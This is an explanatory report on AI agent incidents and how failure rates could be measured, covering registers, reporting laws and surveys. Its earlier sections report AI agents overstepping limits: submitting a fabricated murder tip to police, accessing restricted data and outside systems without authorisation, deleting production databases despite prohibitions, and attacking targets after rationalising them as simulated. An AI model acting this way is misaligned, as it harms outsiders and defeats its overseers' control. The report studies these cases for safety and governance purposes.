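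Pan and colleagues say incidents in cyber tests involve all four levels, starting with an agent that finds a way out to the internet and continues past its sandbox. That description doesn't fit AISI's case well, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox. The clearer failures were in conduct and governance. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026), Anthropic pointed out that the prompts set no specific limits on internet use. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training did not need such limits.

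### A false tip about a murder

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models: running commands on an outside server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching restricted data and getting around limits on a web tool. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

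One incident involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages during an automated test. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent a tip written as if by a witness who had seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

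The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them. That was on 7 October, or 8 October according to Anthropic. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

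Anthropic believes Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That may well be right, but a detective who received the tip would have had to follow it up whatever the model's purpose. The tip was a conduct failure. Anthropic's governance also failed, because it had the records but took 72 days to notice what was in them.

One case arose during ordinary work at Anthropic, which is closer to deployment than a test is. During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee.

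Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. It also built software that blocked all of these cases in tests. This is only modest evidence that the software would block future cases, because the developers knew what it had to catch.

A longer list of prohibitions would probably have prevented the false tip, but it would not have saved Lemkin's database, because his agent ignored a prohibition it already had. Limits enforced by separate software could have prevented both failures.

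### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic had already disclosed more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

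Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three such incidents on 30 July. In August, while preparing records for METR, it found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. These also had internet access, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

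### Faults and outages in the service

A deployed model can also fail because of component failures in the servers that run it. Willison (2025) quotes a notice in which Anthropic said a bug had lowered the quality of some Claude Sonnet 4 answers from 5 August to 4 September 2025. A second bug affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 for ten days, and an earlier one had affected two Opus models for 56.5 hours.

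Anthropic explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that the longest-lasting of the three bugs sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August made it worse, and it affected 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The service stayed online, so a customer who monitored only whether it responded would not have detected the problem.

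Chu, Talluri and colleagues analysed eight services from three providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models* (2025). ChatGPT's failures took longer to resolve than Claude's but happened less often. OpenAI's services were also better isolated from each other, so a failure in one was less likely to coincide with a failure in another.

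Recovery time and frequency together determine how much of the time a service is available:

$$\text{availability} = \frac{\text{average time between failures}}{\text{average time between failures} + \text{average recovery time}}$$

A service that runs for 240 hours between failures and takes one hour to recover is available 99.6% of the time, and so is one that runs for 960 hours and takes four hours to recover. A company whose staff can wait one hour but not four should choose the first, even though it fails more often. Availability also includes time when a service is running but giving bad answers, so a month of degraded answers would not lower the percentage.

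### How teams limit agents in production

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 deployments in depth, covering agents that did not make the news. It found that 68% of production agents take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, and that 74% of teams rely mainly on people to evaluate the results. Practitioners named reliability as their biggest challenge.

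These figures suggest that many teams expected failures and limited their agents' autonomy. A limit on steps helps against errors that build up over a long task, but PocketOS lost its database in one step. The survey also describes practice in 2025, when agents were less capable, and it provides more information about teams whose agents reached production than about those that gave up. It measured how teams work, but not how often their agents fail or how quickly they recover.

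### Who notices a failure, and when

| Incident | Setting | Time to detection | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | Deployment | Up to three months | The customer |
| Replit deletion | Deployment | About a day at most | The user |
| PocketOS deletion | Deployment | Less than a day | The company |
| AISI's cyber test | Testing | Up to three days | AISI's security staff |
| False police tip | Testing | 72 days | Anthropic |
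| January 2026 intrusion | Testing | About seven months | Anthropic |

For Air Canada, the time is measured up to the employee's admission. People who lose their own data notice quickly. In the two slowest cases, the harm or potential harm fell on outsiders, and the company that had the logs wasn't looking for it. If this pattern holds generally, published incidents will overrepresent failures that hurt the agent's own user and underrepresent those that affect other people.

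Early detection also doesn't guarantee a quick recovery. PocketOS learned of its loss within a day but waited until 27 April for its data, while Lemkin could restore his as soon as he tried.

### What the reports show about causes

Incident reports provide their most convincing evidence about safeguards. Engineers can check whether Railway asked for confirmation before a deletion and where it kept the backups, and they can test whether a delay would have saved the data. But they can't tell from the PocketOS incident alone how many companies with the same setup never lose data. Perrow made the same complaint about accident investigations.

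The reports are much less convincing about why a model acted as it did. Crane wrote that the agent "confessed in writing", and Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked. A model produces such explanations afterward, when asked, and they may have little to do with what led to the action. The people who write the reports also have interests, so they are not neutral witnesses. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and Anthropic stressed AISI's permissive test conditions, though both may be right.

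Experiments can test the explanations that an incident report suggests. AISI had found that some of its prompts wrongly led agents to believe that the exercise was impossible by the intended route, but some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Another possible explanation was that Mythos 5 thought the people it was deceiving were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in a simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A sincere mistake about the simulation therefore doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Models from other developers gave similar results, so the cause is probably not specific to Mythos 5.

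### Why the reports cannot give failure rates

Unlike most incident reports, AISI's gives the total number of runs: unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122, or 8%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports them in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. The plausible range for the true rate in that exercise would be 11% to 35% if the runs were independent, but they weren't, because some agents used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. The runs also covered only one difficult exercise, with open internet access and the usual filters off, so the 21% shouldn't be applied to ordinary uses of Mythos 5, such as tidying a spreadsheet.

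Most incident reports have no denominator. For example, nobody knows how many agents could have deleted a live database in April 2026 but didn't. Even a company with complete records has to decide which records to count. Anthropic's first search found three intrusions in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. Its wider search found four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because it includes many transcripts in which an intrusion was unlikely or impossible. A useful rate would count only the runs in which Claude could reach outside systems.

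The numerator is uncertain too. AISI's case can be counted as 19 actions, 10 runs or one incident. Early reports can also misstate the harm. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an OECD database, records "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data.

For these reasons, Pan and colleagues use incident narratives to classify causes and do not calculate rates from them. Companies that run agents could calculate rates from their own logs. For example, a company that found four unauthorised deletions in two million tasks with access to live data could report a rate of two per million, with a plausible range of about 0.5 to 5, if its search caught every such deletion.

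## Incident registers, reporting duties and surveys

Outsiders can't see a company's logs, so most public figures on AI failures come from counts of news stories or from surveys of executives. Some laws now require companies to report serious incidents to a government, but the companies don't have to publish those reports.

### What gets into a register

The AI Incident Database, run by a US nonprofit, grew out of a spreadsheet that Sean McGregor started in 2018. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident. The database held 6,173 reports in May 2026, according to McGregor's *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). It lists far fewer incidents, because several reports often describe the same one. Incident numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November, which slightly overstates the total because editors retire some numbers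 when they merge duplicates.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event that caused harm or nearly did, then ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Editors normally leave out forecasts, benchmark failures and routine outages. Entries record public allegations, and the editors do not rule on whether each one is true.

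The database's editors count a near miss when a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power. They usually don't count one when the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because its safeguard worked as designed. The database therefore leaves out many cases in which safeguards succeeded, so nobody can use it to estimate how often they do.

The OECD automates almost the whole process, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups them into events and passes on those that involve AI. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the event receives the most common label. Articles that appear more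 than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event, so a long court case could produce several entries.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards when its newest entry was dated 10 November 2026. That is about ten times the AI Incident Database's total, partly because the monitor includes hazards. One hazard is a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years, and another is Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components. The labels can also be wrong. The model labelled AI-assisted attacks in Hyderabad a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred, although they had caused significant fraud according to the event's summary.

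Human editors also introduce patterns into the database. Between May and July 2026 they added 148 incidents, including a cluster from Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of fake election videos led him to search older local news there. He warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The database probably also overrepresents English-language news, wealthy countries and prominent companies.

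### How reports can double while the failure rate falls

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That 55% rise doesn't show that AI systems became less reliable, because the number of reports depends on three quantities:

$$\text{reports} = \text{exposure} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{share of failures reported}$$

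In this invented example, reports double in the second year for either of two reasons, although the failure rate halves.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, with more use | Year 2, with more press attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 million | 40 million | 10 million |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Share reported | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Reports | 20 | 40 | 40 |

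More use could explain the 40 reports, in which case twice as many failures happen even though the system is safer per task. More press attention could also explain them, in which case only half as many failures happen. The reports alone are not enough to tell which explanation is true.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods and comparing the trends. They call the trend "mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per use falls, and "escalating" if both rise. McGregor puts driverless cars in the "mitigating" category. Comparing trends helps because a constant reporting bias cancels out. If the press always reports 2% of failures, twice as many reports means twice as many failures. The bias doesn't cancel out when the share of failures reported changes, as in the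 last column.

Their own test case shows how abruptly it can change. They estimated how many conversations with US users involved an AI system encouraging suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage it. A language model found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimate rose from two conversations to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 12 entries concerned individual people, but three were composites, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users, so most of the increase presumably reflects new disclosures.

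The OECD also plots incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news, and that share has fallen. Using a share corrects for growing coverage of AI, but it isn't a failure rate either, because it is measured against the amount of AI news rather than how much AI is used.

### Who has to tell a government

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require some companies to report incidents.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
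|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, and sometimes the organisations using them | Serious incidents | National authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
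| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

The EU counts an incident as serious if it involves a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's list is narrower. It covers deaths and injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer outside a test in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The deletion of PocketOS's database would probably not qualify under either law, since nobody was hurt and the company got its data back.

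SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The EU has postponed its main obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027, so Article 73 will probably have little effect before then.

As of December 2026, these laws have produced little public information. Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU reports go to different bodies, none of which has a mandate to combine or publish them. California must publish an anonymised summary every year, but the first is not due until January 2027. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates countries' arrangements, sensibly treats published incident records and a legal duty to report as separate criteria.

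More reporting duties are planned. New York's begin in 2027. According to the OECD monitor, an OpenAI agent breached a government health website in June, and Australia's prime minister then announced a regulator that will require rapid incident reports. A bill in the US Congress, H.R. 9333, would define the main terms and take a first step toward federal reporting.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

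These laws mostly cover harm that has already happened, while aviation reporting also covers near misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential system that NASA runs for the FAA, the US aviation regulator. A pilot who strays into another aircraft's path can report it even if nobody else noticed.

Pilots have good reasons to file reports. NASA has no power to punish them, and it removes identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot files within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA's analysts also read the reports and alert the people who can fix a hazard. This step is essential because, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out, collecting reports does not reduce risk by itself.

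The EU's aviation rules include both mandatory and voluntary reporting, and keep reports confidential. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites them as evidence that the law can require reports without punishing the people who make them, and suggests a similar approach for Article 73.

AI companies fear reporting failures for a different reason than pilots do. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor argues that a company that documents harm creates evidence that people suing it could obtain. Protecting the engineer who reports a problem won't help if the company's lawyers discourage anyone from writing it down. *Beyond Training* (2026) relays a proposal to separate reporting from liability and set up independent investigators.

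But broad immunity could deprive injured people of compensation. A narrower rule, close to the FAA's, would protect only reports of events in which nobody was harmed. McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, because companies already share information about software vulnerabilities and disclosure threatens them less.

Even a successful near-miss reporting system doesn't produce a failure rate. Reporting to NASA's aviation safety system is voluntary, so a rise in reports may mean only that more pilots are filing them.

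### What three surveys asked

Surveys don't rely on press reports, but they depend on what respondents count as an incident. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) states that 75% of organisations "have experienced an AI failure in the last year". It takes the figure from another BSI report, *The cost of AI failure*, and does not define failure. It also describes a poll of 1,287 business leaders in nine markets, but does not state whether the 75% comes from it. BSI sells standards, training and certification, so it benefits when companies worry about AI governance.

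IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) reports a survey of 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The polling firm Censuswide conducted the survey in September 2026. Eighty percent of the executives said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year. Incidents included agent failures, data exposure, wrong decisions and security breaches. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that IBM sells AI technology and consulting, and that the 80% figure is not an incident rate for all companies.

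The two figures can't measure the same thing, because then more organisations would have had an incident reach the board than had any failure at all.

The percentage of companies reporting an incident can also be high when their AI systems are fairly reliable. Suppose each system independently has a 5% chance of a serious incident in a year. A company with five systems then has a 23% chance of at least one incident, and a company with 32 has an 81% chance. A survey of large employers will therefore tend to find a high percentage. A company with one incident also counts the same as a company with a hundred.

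IBM also reports that only 40% of the organisations that had an incident changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. As Nordqvist points out, the others may have retrained staff or fixed the software.

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, asked about preparation instead. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 71% of organisations had run no exercises for responding to AI incidents and only 3% had mature, formal instructions, but it gives no sample size. ISACA's scenarios include phishing by attackers who use AI, which can happen to a company with no AI systems of its own. ISACA's strategy chief recommended an AI "maturity model" alongside the results, and ISACA owns the institute behind that model.

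The ISACA figure is still the most relevant of the three to containment. A company that has never rehearsed shutting down an agent or restoring its data has little evidence that it could do either in an emergency.

### The minimum record for a failure rate

To calculate a useful rate, a company or regulator needs six pieces of information.

| Field | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|
| System version | An update can change the rate without anyone noticing |
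| Exposure | Heavily used systems look worse than they are |
| Failure definition | Two companies may count different things |
| Severity | A misspelt name counts as much as a lost database |
| Detection time | Recent periods look too good |
| Correction | Nobody can tell whether the harm was contained |

The AI Incident Database records dates, harms and some responses, but not exposure. It often names a product without its version, and Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its name. The OECD published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* in 2025 and is developing a way for people to submit incidents in that format.

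Suppose a company defines a failure as a refund that breaks its policy. In March, version 1 of its agent handles 2 million requests and makes 60 such refunds, or 30 per million. In April, version 2 handles 1.5 million requests and the company finds 15 such refunds, or 10 per million. If the company didn't record version numbers, it would calculate a combined rate of about 21 per million, which is wrong for both versions.

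Detection time changes the result again. If the company has found all of March's failures by the end of April but only half of April's, version 2 made about 30 wrong refunds, or 20 per million. The update then reduced the failure rate by a third, not two-thirds. Severity and correction records would show how much money the company lost and how much it recovered.

Such detailed records could identify the company, which would weaken the confidentiality that encourages reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends categories broad enough that each contains enough reports. For example, a regulator could publish version 2's exposure as "1 to 2 million requests". With 30 failures, the rate would be between 15 and 30 per million, which is less precise than an exact figure but still far more informative than a count of news stories.
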